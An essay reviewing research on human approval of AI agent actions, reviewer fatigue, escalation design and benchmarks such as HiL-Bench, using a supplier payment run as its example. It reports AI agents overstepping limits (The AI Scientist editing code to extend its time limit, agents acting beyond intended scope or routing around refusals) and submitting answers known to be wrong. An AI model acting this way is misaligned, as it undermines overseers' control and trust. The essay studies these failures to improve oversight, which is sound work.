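A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are inattentive. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users accept 93% of requests, and Anthropic put the figure at 97% in August. If 97% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Approving requests that are known to be bad does show inattention, so the planted commands are better evidence.

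Users' settings also suggest that they tire of being asked. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that let some commands run without a request. Many of these rules allow any code written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. 62% of users had either switched off the requests at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

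Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. Users chose which mode to use, so those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, but the result is consistent with the experiment.

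People do better when they expect trouble. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands against the clock. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player missed a third of them. Players missed 11.7% of the most obvious threats, such as deleting a whole disk. Some players caught every threat by refusing nearly everything. Overall, 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

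Anthropic's testers did far worse than the players. This may be partly because the two groups saw different commands and the players knew what they were looking for. But the gap also fits a familiar finding from research on airport screening and medical scans that people miss more targets when targets are rare, and fraud is very rare in a real payment run.

As users gain experience, they seem to stop checking each step and instead intervene when something looks wrong. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9% of turns instead of 5%. This can work well for code, where a user can usually undo a bad edit, but it would work badly for payments, because the manager might notice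 a mistake only after the money had gone.

### The case against relying on a human in the loop

A common answer to the risks of AI agents is to put a "human in the loop", meaning a person who can check and stop them. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that a person's presence doesn't make oversight effective. They base this partly on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests coding agents. They say effective oversight has four parts: knowing what the system can and can't do, seeing what it does, being able to control it, and intervening in time. Companies tend to supply the last part, such as a pause button or an approval request, and neglect the other three.

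Before the bank released the money for the $48,000 invoice, the manager would need to know that the checking agent can't tell whether a bank account is genuine, see that the account had changed, and be able to hold that invoice without cancelling the other 119. A screen that shows only a total and an "approve" button provides none of this.

A good final result does not show that the agent respected its limits. Passi and Singh give the example of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When an experiment ran past its time limit, the system tried to edit the code to extend the limit, when it should have made the experiment faster. Someone who read only the finished results would not have known about the attempt.

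Better agents don't necessarily make the job easier, because people become complacent about a system that is nearly always right. They may also lose the ability to notice when it is wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems erodes the skills that oversight requires. (Passi co-wrote both works, so they aren't independent.) A manager who hasn't matched an invoice to a purchase order for two years may struggle to catch the mistakes of an agent that does it every day.

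When something goes wrong, the person who clicked "approve" is easy to blame. Passi and Singh use the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is held responsible for a failure that others had more power to prevent. They want to divide the responsibility between the companies that build agents, which decide what users can see and control, and the companies that deploy them, which decide how much time and authority reviewers have.

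One reply is that the problem is asking too many questions, and that people can handle a few well-chosen ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that Microsoft has argued to the US government that agents should escalate only high-impact or uncertain actions. People using Claude Code reject plans much more often than single actions, which supports this view. Passi and Singh also want designers to choose a few points where the work stops so that a person can inspect it.

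I think the reply is right about volume, but volume isn't the whole explanation. Anthropic's testers caught about three times the share of dangerous commands early in a session that they caught later, but even early on they missed five out of six. Selecting the questions well could help more, because more of them would then involve real problems. If the checking agent asks about three doubtful invoices and one is fraudulent, the manager sees real problems about as often as a player in Wauters's game does. If it asks about all 120, the rate is closer to that in Anthropic's experiment.

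This evidence is indirect. A better test would plant the same fraudulent invoice among 120 requests for some managers and among three for others, then compare how often each group caught it. It should also vary the information in the request. A manager could see either "Approve payment to supplier?" or "This supplier's bank account changed on Tuesday, and nobody has phoned to confirm" for the same payment, but would know what to check only from the second.

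### What a valid approval contains

Even a careful answer can do harm if an agent applies it to something the person didn't have in mind. Anthropic tested its automated check on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had correctly flagged the danger but wrongly counted something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. A user who approves one action also hasn't approved the next similar one.

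Delegation makes this worse because a sub-agent sees the lead agent's instructions as if they came from a user, so everything the lead agent asks for appears to have the user's approval. Anthropic therefore checks the task before the lead agent hands it over, while it can still tell that the idea came from an agent, and checks again when the results come back.

An approval for the payment run should be specific enough for a program to check. It might look like this:

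| Question | Answer for the $48,000 invoice |
|---|---|
| Which action? | Include this invoice in Friday's batch, paying $48,000 to the new account, with the account number written out in full |
| What scope? | This payment only, and any change to the amount, supplier or account cancels the approval |
| On what evidence? | The invoice, the supplier's old bank details, and a record of a call to a number the company already had |
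| Who may give it? | The finance manager, or a named deputy after noon on Friday, but never an agent |
| When does it expire? | After one use, or at 5 p.m. on Friday |
| What if nobody answers? | The invoice stays out of the batch, and the batch summary says so |
| What if principals disagree? | The invoice stays out until the chief financial officer decides |

This approval doesn't release any money. The manager still has to approve the finished batch, and that approval should cover exactly the file the manager saw. The bank can enforce this by computing a short fingerprint of the file when the manager approves it and refusing any file with a different fingerprint. If the batch agent then changes even a single digit, it has to ask again. MasDrift's automatic confirmations couldn't test whether an approval matched the action that followed.

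*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) specifies how software could handle the request itself. In this design, a control program can interrupt an agent in six ways: pause, escalate, narrow, modify, defer and roll back. The "escalate" operation takes the agent's current state, the context for the decision and the authority who should decide, then suspends the agent and registers a pending approval.

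The person can reply with any of the six operations, which is more useful than just a yes or no. The manager might modify the batch by removing one invoice, or narrow the batch agent's permissions until someone has phoned the supplier. The manager might also escalate again, to the chief financial officer.

Tallam's "escalate", however, has no time limit, so an unanswered question could suspend an agent indefinitely. "Pause" can have one, but the agent resumes when the time runs out, which would be a dangerous default for a payment. "Defer" has a deadline after which the control program reconsiders and may choose a different operation. A developer who uses this design for the payment run would have to add a deadline to "escalate" and a rule for what happens when it passes. Tallam has tested the core of the control program but not the full system with live agents.

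The deadline should depend on how often people are available. Suppose the manager is free to answer in one working hour out of four, at random. If the agent asks at the start of an eight-hour Friday, there is a 10% chance (0.75⁸) that the manager doesn't answer that day. If it asks at the start of Thursday, the chance of no answer by the end of Friday falls to 1%. The checking agent should therefore look for changed bank accounts first and leave routine matching for later. Adding a deputy who is equally busy, and whose free hours don't depend on the manager's, also reduces the Friday figure to 1% if the agent can ask both from the start.

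When nobody answers, the system should do whatever is easiest to undo. Anthropic's automated check ends the whole process if it has blocked an agent repeatedly and there is no human to ask. In the payment run, the system would do better to leave out the doubtful invoice and carry on preparing the other 119. The company may owe a late fee, but it can still pay the supplier on Monday.

A deputy creates a risk, because an agent that the manager has refused could ask the deputy the same question. The deputy should therefore be able to see the refusal, which should bind everyone with the same authority until new evidence turns up.

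Disagreements between principals need a similar rule. If the finance director approves the payment and the manager refuses, the agents shouldn't go by whichever message came last. The company could require both approvals, or let one of them decide on payments of a certain size. Either way, a program outside the model should apply the rule, because the models in Yang and colleagues' tests handled such conflicts unreliably. The director may lose a delivery while the invoice is on hold, so the question to the chief financial officer needs a deadline as well.

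### What official guidance asks for

Three official or semi-official documents deal with this kind of oversight. The Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government. The third document, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, is the only one that is law.

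| | Singapore companion report | Australian report | Article 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When should a human decide? | At set points that depend on risk, reversibility and sensitivity | For high-impact, irreversible, external, novel or low-confidence actions | Not specified, but oversight must match the risk and the system's autonomy |
| What about tired or trusting reviewers? | Warns of approval fatigue and suggests combining several kinds of review | Limits each reviewer's load and tests reviewers with planted errors | People must be able to stay aware of their tendency to trust the system too much |
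| Who can stop the system? | Humans, through controls that the agent can't tamper with | Reviewers, who can also revoke access and undo actions | The person overseeing it, through a stop button or similar procedure |
| What about sub-agents? | Whoever runs the coordinating software oversees the whole chain | Stopping the lead agent should also stop its sub-agents | No specific rule |

Article 14 covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or to assess people's creditworthiness. Software that pays a company's suppliers would probably fall outside it. For high-risk systems, the Act also requires the organisation using them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, which addresses part of Passi and Singh's complaint. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission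 proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A company would need to check the timetable in force for its type of system.

The Australian report is the most useful for someone running a review team. It recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer and tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on them and how often they overrule the agent. If the load goes over the maximum, the company should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The report also suggests reserving a share of ordinary decisions for people, so that they keep the skills Mitchell and colleagues expect them to lose. It doesn't give a figure for the maximum load, and no single figure would suit both $60 stationery invoices and $48,000 transfers.

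The companion report favours "graduated autonomy", in which agents need fewer approvals as they prove reliable. How much proof this takes depends on the stakes. By the escalation thresholds worked out earlier, an agent should decide alone about the $60 stationery invoice only if its error rate is below one in three. Eight correct decisions in a row would be reasonable evidence of that, because an agent with a higher error rate would get all eight right less than 5% of the time. For the $48,000 invoice, the limit is one in 2,400, and the same standard requires about 7,200 correct decisions in a row. At 120 invoices a month, that would take five years. Even then, the record would mostly concern suppliers who hadn't changed their bank accounts. Graduated autonomy therefore suits small, frequent decisions but helps little with rare, expensive ones.

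Reviewers need to be tested too, and planting errors is a good way to do it, provided the bank can't pay a planted invoice. Suppose the company plants one bad invoice a week and the manager catches 12 of the first 20. The best estimate of the manager's catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. After nearly five months, the company still couldn't tell whether the manager misses a quarter of bad invoices or more than half.

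## Testing whether agents ask at the right time

Planting problems with known answers can test agents as well as managers. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, published in April 2026 by Scale Labs, the research arm of the data company Scale AI, contains 300 tasks that each lack something essential. It measures whether an agent notices the gap and asks a human about it.

### How HiL-Bench works

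Half of the tasks are software engineering, and in the other half the agent turns an English request into a database query. The designers chose tasks from existing benchmarks that leading models could already complete, and human annotators added 1,131 gaps, usually three to five per task. In 42% of the gaps a piece of information is missing, in 36% a request has several valid readings, and in 22% two instructions contradict each other. For example, one request concerns "overcrowded" schools, but neither the database nor its documentation defines the term.

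The agent finds most gaps only while searching the code or the database. It also can't guess the answers. The designers discarded any task that agents passed at least 5% of the time without asking. They also discarded any task that no model passed at least 85% of the time when given all the answers.

A language model, Llama 3.3 70B, stands in for the human and has a list of the gaps and their answers. If the agent's question targets a gap on the list, the model returns the stored answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". Very broad questions count as irrelevant, and a question that covers several gaps gets the answer to only one.

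The main measure of asking is Ask-F1:

precision = questions that target a gap ÷ all questions

recall = gaps the agent asked about ÷ all gaps

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

This average (the harmonic mean) is low if either number is low. An agent that asks fifty questions to find all four gaps has perfect recall but a precision of 0.08, so its Ask-F1 is 0.15. A separate measure, pass@3, is the share of tasks that an agent gets right in at least one of three attempts.

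### What the models did

Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the original results, passed 90.7% of the database tasks when it had all the information from the start. When it had to ask for missing information, it passed 39.3% of the database tasks and only 9% of the coding tasks. The researchers suggest that a model can fill almost any gap in a coding task with a plausible guess based on general engineering practice, whereas an undefined business term is easier to recognise as a gap.

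A language model's classification of more than 3,600 failed runs revealed three patterns. First, OpenAI's models tended to act confidently on wrong beliefs. GPT-5.3 Codex asked an average of one question per database task, although each task had about four gaps. Second, Claude Opus 4.6 often detected a problem but carried on. In 8 of 20 database failures where it had pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted its answer despite clear evidence that the answer was wrong, even though it could have asked. The third pattern was asking many imprecise questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro asked 6.6 questions per database task, and only 36% of them were on target.

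Training can change these habits. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B, a much smaller model, with a reward of 0.3 for each question that found a gap, a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and a final reward equal to the share of gaps found. Precision, recall and pass@3 all improved on tasks the model hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on coding tasks, and vice versa, which suggests that it learned something more general than a list of things to ask about.

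The reward determines how readily an agent should ask. On a task with four gaps, finding one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 and a wasted question loses 0.1, so asking is worthwhile if the chance of finding a new gap is above about 15%. A company whose manager is very busy, or whose mistakes are very expensive, would want a different threshold.

### Scores at the end of 2026

Newer models do far better. On Scale Labs' current leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3% and Grok 4.7 scores 76.0%, each with a margin of error of about four points. GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model involved in the July deletions, scores 32.3%, lower than its predecessor, GPT-5.5.

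The leaderboard doesn't label its scores, but they are almost certainly pass@3. GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 score 4.3% and 9.7%, close to their earlier pass@3 of 4% and 9% and far below their Ask-F1 of 28% and 34%. But some older models' scores have risen without explanation. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 24% to 38.3% across both kinds of task, so a change in the test or its settings may account for part of the improvement since April. On the current list, though, Fable 5.2 still scores twice as high as Opus 4.6. Without new Ask-F1 figures, it isn't clear whether the newer models ask better questions or just more of them.

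The software around a model matters too. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran HiL-Bench tasks in commercial coding tools. With default settings, Codex running GPT-5.5 had a pass@3 of 7%, and Claude Code running Opus 4.7 had 3%. Instructions that pressed the agent to ask raised Codex's pass@3 to 53% and its average number of questions from 0.5 to 4.7. Claude Code's best result was 15%. Withdrawing its permission to work out the answer from existing code had more effect than telling it that it must ask.

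A company therefore has to test the configuration it will use. It should also be careful about copying instructions that tell an agent it will fail unless it asks. Every HiL-Bench task needs questions but most invoices don't, so an agent with such instructions could do well on HiL-Bench and still send the manager 120 questions.

### Two agents with the same Ask-F1

Suppose two agents work on the same task, which has four gaps, and are penalized 20 points for each gap they miss and 1 point for each question they ask. Agent X asks two questions, both good, and misses two gaps. Agent Y asks eight questions, four of them good, and misses no gaps.

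| | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 2 ÷ 2 = 1 | 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5 |
| Recall | 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5 | 4 ÷ 4 = 1 |
| Ask-F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Cost of missed gaps | 2 × 20 = 40 | 0 |
| Cost of questions | 2 | 8 |
| Total cost | 42 | 8 |

Y is the better agent whenever missing a gap is more than three times as bad as asking a question. Y would also tend to score higher on Pass@3, because an agent can't normally solve a HiL-Bench task while a gap is still open.

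Real models show the same problem. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 had similar Ask-F1 scores in an earlier set of results, 0.43 and 0.40. But Gemini found 48% of the gaps with a precision of 39%, while Kimi found 29% with a precision of 62%. Under the penalties above, Gemini's total is about 44 per task and Kimi's is about 55. If the penalty for asking a question were more than 5, Kimi's total would be lower.

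A cost-weighted score can be written as

total cost = questions × cost of a question + sum of the costs of the gaps missed

Ask-F1 needs only counts, while this score needs a price for the human's time and for each gap, in the same units. In the payment run, a question costs $20, and passing along the $48,000 invoice without comment is worth $2,380 less than asking. But if a $60 stationery invoice has a 10% chance of being wrong, ignoring the doubt loses an average of $6, which is less than the $20 question, so the agent shouldn't ask. Ask-F1 would still reward asking. Giving recall more weight would separate X from Y, but would still treat the two invoices as equally important.

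The tester also needs to know how often the human answers correctly. For single decisions, the experiments in *Act or Escalate?* told the model how much worse an error was than a question. For a whole payment run, the weights given to errors and questions will be rough guesses, so a company could calculate the total with several sets of weights and see whether the same system comes out ahead each time. Ask-F1 remains useful for a public leaderboard, where users of the models won't agree on the weights.

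### What other tests withhold and score

Several other benchmarks give agents incomplete requests. *AppWorld-UL* (Chen, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) has agents run errands in simulated versions of apps such as Amazon and Spotify. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated iPhone belonging to an invented person with 3,051 recorded past activities. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) adapts 48 practical computing tasks, such as setting directory permissions. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents vague instructions for maintaining software systems.

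| Test | What it withholds | Does anyone answer? | What it scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale Labs | Facts that the agent can't guess or look up | Yes, if the question is specific | Ask-F1 and finished tasks |
| Chen and colleagues | A choice between options, a replacement for an impossible goal, or approval | Yes | The final result, and whether the agent asked every required question |
| Ning and colleagues | Details that the user's history reveals, and details that only the user knows | Yes | Finished actions, correct details, precision and recall |
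| Huang and colleagues | The goal, the context or the limits, either blurred or removed | No | Finished work and compliance with limits |
| Ji and colleagues | The exact action, its target, or how far its effects reach | No approval step | Actions on the wrong target or beyond the intended scope |

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty lies in asking. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 41.8% of their 516 tasks when it had to ask, 78.1% when it had the answers from the start, and 12.8% when the user refused to answer. The best model they tested, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 48.6%. Their main score ignores precision because an agent may reasonably ask about something the designers hadn't anticipated. This is fairer to the agent than replying "irrelevant question", but it also means the score doesn't penalise an agent for pestering the user.

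The iPhone benchmark penalises agents for asking questions whose answers are in the user's history, but their main fault was asking too little. Claude Opus 5, which had the best recall, asked about only 44% of the details that only the user knew. Some agents never noticed that there was a decision to make, including one that booked a trip using whatever dates the app had filled in.

Ning and colleagues then made Claude Sonnet 5 look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Recall rose from 26% to 85% and the share of successful tasks from 39% to 54%, but precision fell from 60% to 43%. Based on these figures, the extra phase added about 1.4 questions per task and reduced missed details by 0.53 per task. It was worthwhile if missing a detail is worse than asking about 2.7 more questions. That is surely true for a bank account, but might not be for a seat preference.

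Agents are especially poor at asking about limits nobody has mentioned. When Huang and colleagues removed the limits from the request, agents finished 77.5% of tasks, slightly more than with full instructions. They complied with the intended limits in only 4.7% of runs, and in none of the runs where they finished the task. The agents hadn't seen the rules they were judged by, so it would be harsh to call this disobedience.

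Agents in that experiment got no reply to their questions. To estimate the effect of replies, the researchers took each run in which an agent asked a question and replaced its result with the same system's average result under full instructions. Estimated compliance rose only to 9.4%, because agents rarely asked. So a finance manager who forgets to mention new bank accounts can't count on the checking agent to ask about them.

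Ji and colleagues studied the actions that follow from such guesses. They wrote 69 tasks based on real incidents or documented tool behaviour, and varied the wording of each in 32 ways without changing the correct action. The agents ran without an approval step. Depending on the agent and model, between 55.8% and 67.8% of runs affected the wrong target, went beyond the intended scope, or both. The paper describes this once as a share of all runs and once as a share of those in which the agent acted. Agents acted on the wrong object mainly because the target was vague. They were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would affect a shared or live system. This test detects errors like Sol's deletion of the wrong virtual machines.

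### When the question comes

An agent can ask a good question too late. *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark that removes information from long tasks, flags agents that begin critical steps before asking about what is missing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) studies the timing of clarification directly and reports that earlier benchmarks of long tasks did not vary it. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) describes confirmation at the end as the dominant approach, in which the agent works from start to finish and the user inspects only the result. For the payment run, a check at the end is acceptable only if the result is a draft, because it is useless once the money has been sent.

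Whether checking just before an irreversible step makes an agent safer depends on what the agent can see at that moment. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents that fill in on-screen forms, some of which would cause harm if submitted. It restored each agent to the point just before submission and asked it to answer "SUBMIT" or "STOP". This reduced harmful submissions by 5 to 12 percentage points and legitimate ones by less than 3 points.

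The benefit came almost entirely from cases where the warning sign was on the page in front of the agent. In those cases, harmful submissions fell by 17 to 27 points. When the agent had read the relevant fact in an email several steps earlier, it usually answered "SUBMIT" and the question changed almost nothing. So a final check of the payment file should show the old and new bank details side by side and repeat the manager's rule. This experiment put the question to the agent itself, so it doesn't show how well a person would have answered.

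### What simulated people do to the results

Real people are slow, expensive and hard to schedule for thousands of runs, so most of these tests use a language model as the user. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with people from four countries on customer-service tasks. Agents' success rates varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the user. Agents scored lower with simulated users than with real ones on hard tasks, and higher on moderately difficult ones.

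*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 simulators and found that, overall, agents succeeded more easily with the simulators. The simulators also gave uniformly positive feedback, whereas the real users said when they were dissatisfied.

Limiting a simulated user to a fixed list of answers helps keep test results consistent. When Chen and colleagues did this with three different models playing the user, GPT-5.5's score ranged only from 39.2% to 44.5%. A manual check found that 4 of 312 replies were wrong. A real manager, however, may misread a question, answer only half of it, or say "looks fine" without opening the attachment. HiL-Bench's simulated human does none of these things, so its scores measure how well agents ask questions of a patient expert.

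Agents may also behave differently if they recognise a test. An agent could ask more than usual because it expects a grader to reward caution, or less because it concludes that no real money is at stake. HiL-Bench's instructions tell the agent that a knowledgeable human is available, and the reply "irrelevant question" is worded identically each time, which would be unusual for a colleague. Testers can't tell from a score how much of an agent's caution comes from such cues. They could remove the cues and see whether the agent asks less, then compare how often it asks with records of ordinary work. The company could also plant blocked invoices in live payment runs, as it would to test the manager.

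### A test for a whole delegating system

The tests above mostly involve one agent and one user. In the payment run, a doubt has to get from the checking agent through the lead agent to the manager, and the answer has to get back to every agent it affects. If the checking agent raises 90% of planted doubts, the lead agent passes on 80% of those intact, and 90% of the answers reach every agent they affect, the whole process works for about 65% of planted doubts (0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9). A test of the checking agent alone would give 90%. A system test should report each rate as well as the total, so developers know which part to fix.

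**Does the question arrive intact?** The tester plants a changed bank account in a record that only the checking agent can read, then uses the log of each run to see whether that agent raised the doubt and what reached the manager. The wording can change along the way, but the question must identify the payment, the reason for doubt, the evidence and the decision needed. "Supplier details updated, OK to proceed?" would fail because it hides the problem. The tester should also plant some questions that the lead agent already knows the answer to and has authority to answer, so that the test doesn't reward a lead agent for forwarding everything.

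Two existing papers cover parts of this. *MAC* (2025) studies whether the agent that receives the request or a specialist further down should question the user. *AgentAsk* (2025) adds a step in which agents clarify messages at hand-offs. This raised average scores by about 3.3 to 3.5 points on maths, general knowledge and coding problems, but the agents question each other, not a person.

**Does the answer reach every agent it binds?** Suppose the manager replies, "Leave this invoice out, and hold any others with new bank details." This binds the checking agent, the batch agent and any agent that the lead agent starts later. The tester should therefore add another invoice with new bank details after the reply and have the lead agent start a new sub-agent to process it. The tester should score what each agent does, because an agent can acknowledge a rule and then break it.

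For approvals, the test should check the reverse, that the agent doesn't extend the answer to new cases. If the manager approves one supplier's new account, the agent should still ask when a second supplier has a new account.

**Do the agents respect a refusal?** The simulated manager refuses a payment shortly before the deadline, but the agents could get around the decision, for example by using another tool that can release the money, asking a deputy, or splitting the payment into smaller ones. The tester counts failed attempts as well as successful ones, because agents that attempt a forbidden payment have disobeyed even if the bank blocks it. In some comparison runs, the manager approves the payment, so that a system can't score well by never paying anyone. In others, new evidence turns up after the refusal, and the agents should ask again.

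Serious violations may be rare, so testing for them takes many runs. Even 300 independent runs without a violation would show, with 95% confidence, only that the true rate is below about 1%.

The simulated manager should sometimes answer at once, sometimes after several hours, and sometimes not at all, to test how the system handles delay. A good system holds only the doubtful invoice and never treats silence as approval. The score should count late fees and idle time against the system, because otherwise a system that stops work at every question would appear safest.

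A simulated manager could tire as the testers in Anthropic's study did, refusing 17% of dangerous requests at first and 5% after 50 or more. Suppose the $48,000 invoice is fraudulent, and one system raises it among three questions while another raises it last among 120. If each question costs $20, the first system's expected cost is 0.83 × $48,000 + 3 × $20 = $39,900. The second system's is 0.95 × $48,000 + 120 × $20 = $48,000, the same as never asking. Recall doesn't capture this difference, because it is perfect for both systems. Ideally, the company would replace these refusal rates with its own manager's, measured by planting errors.

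Tired people also tell agents to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026), simulated users did this during trivial chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. The agent wrote a note for future sessions, which it then received in a later, high-stakes task. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 acted without a necessary check less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of cases and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. In one case, an agent sent a $1.2 million payment run to an unverified account.

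Reviewers rated 93% of the notes as broader than what the user had said. But agents also overgeneralised from the full transcript of the earlier session, so better notes alone wouldn't solve the problem. A test of the payment system should therefore cover several sessions. On Monday the manager might say, "Don't ask me about stationery," and on Friday the tester would check whether the agents still ask about the $48,000.

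The table compares each part of this design with the closest test among those covered so far.

| Part of the system test | Closest existing test | What that test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| An agent notices a gap and asks | Scale Labs, Ning and colleagues | Other agents between it and the human |
| The question arrives unchanged | *AgentAsk* | The human |
| The answer reaches every agent it binds | MasDrift, which tracks limits from the original request | Answers given partway through the work |
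| The agents respect a refusal | Chen and colleagues, whose users can change the plan when asked for approval | Deputies and other agents that offer a way around it |
| The human is slow or absent | The purchasing simulations by Wang and colleagues | A human who makes mistakes |
| The human is tired | Liang and colleagues | The human's own errors |

Running these tests one after another would not be enough to combine them, because the failures interact. If a lead agent drops half the questions, the manager is less tired and may answer the rest better. If a system asks more questions, it may find more fraud, but the manager may also carelessly approve more of it. The tester should therefore run the whole process with one simulated manager whose time and attention carry over from question to question. A small part of the process should then be repeated with real managers to check whether the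 simulated one behaves as they do.
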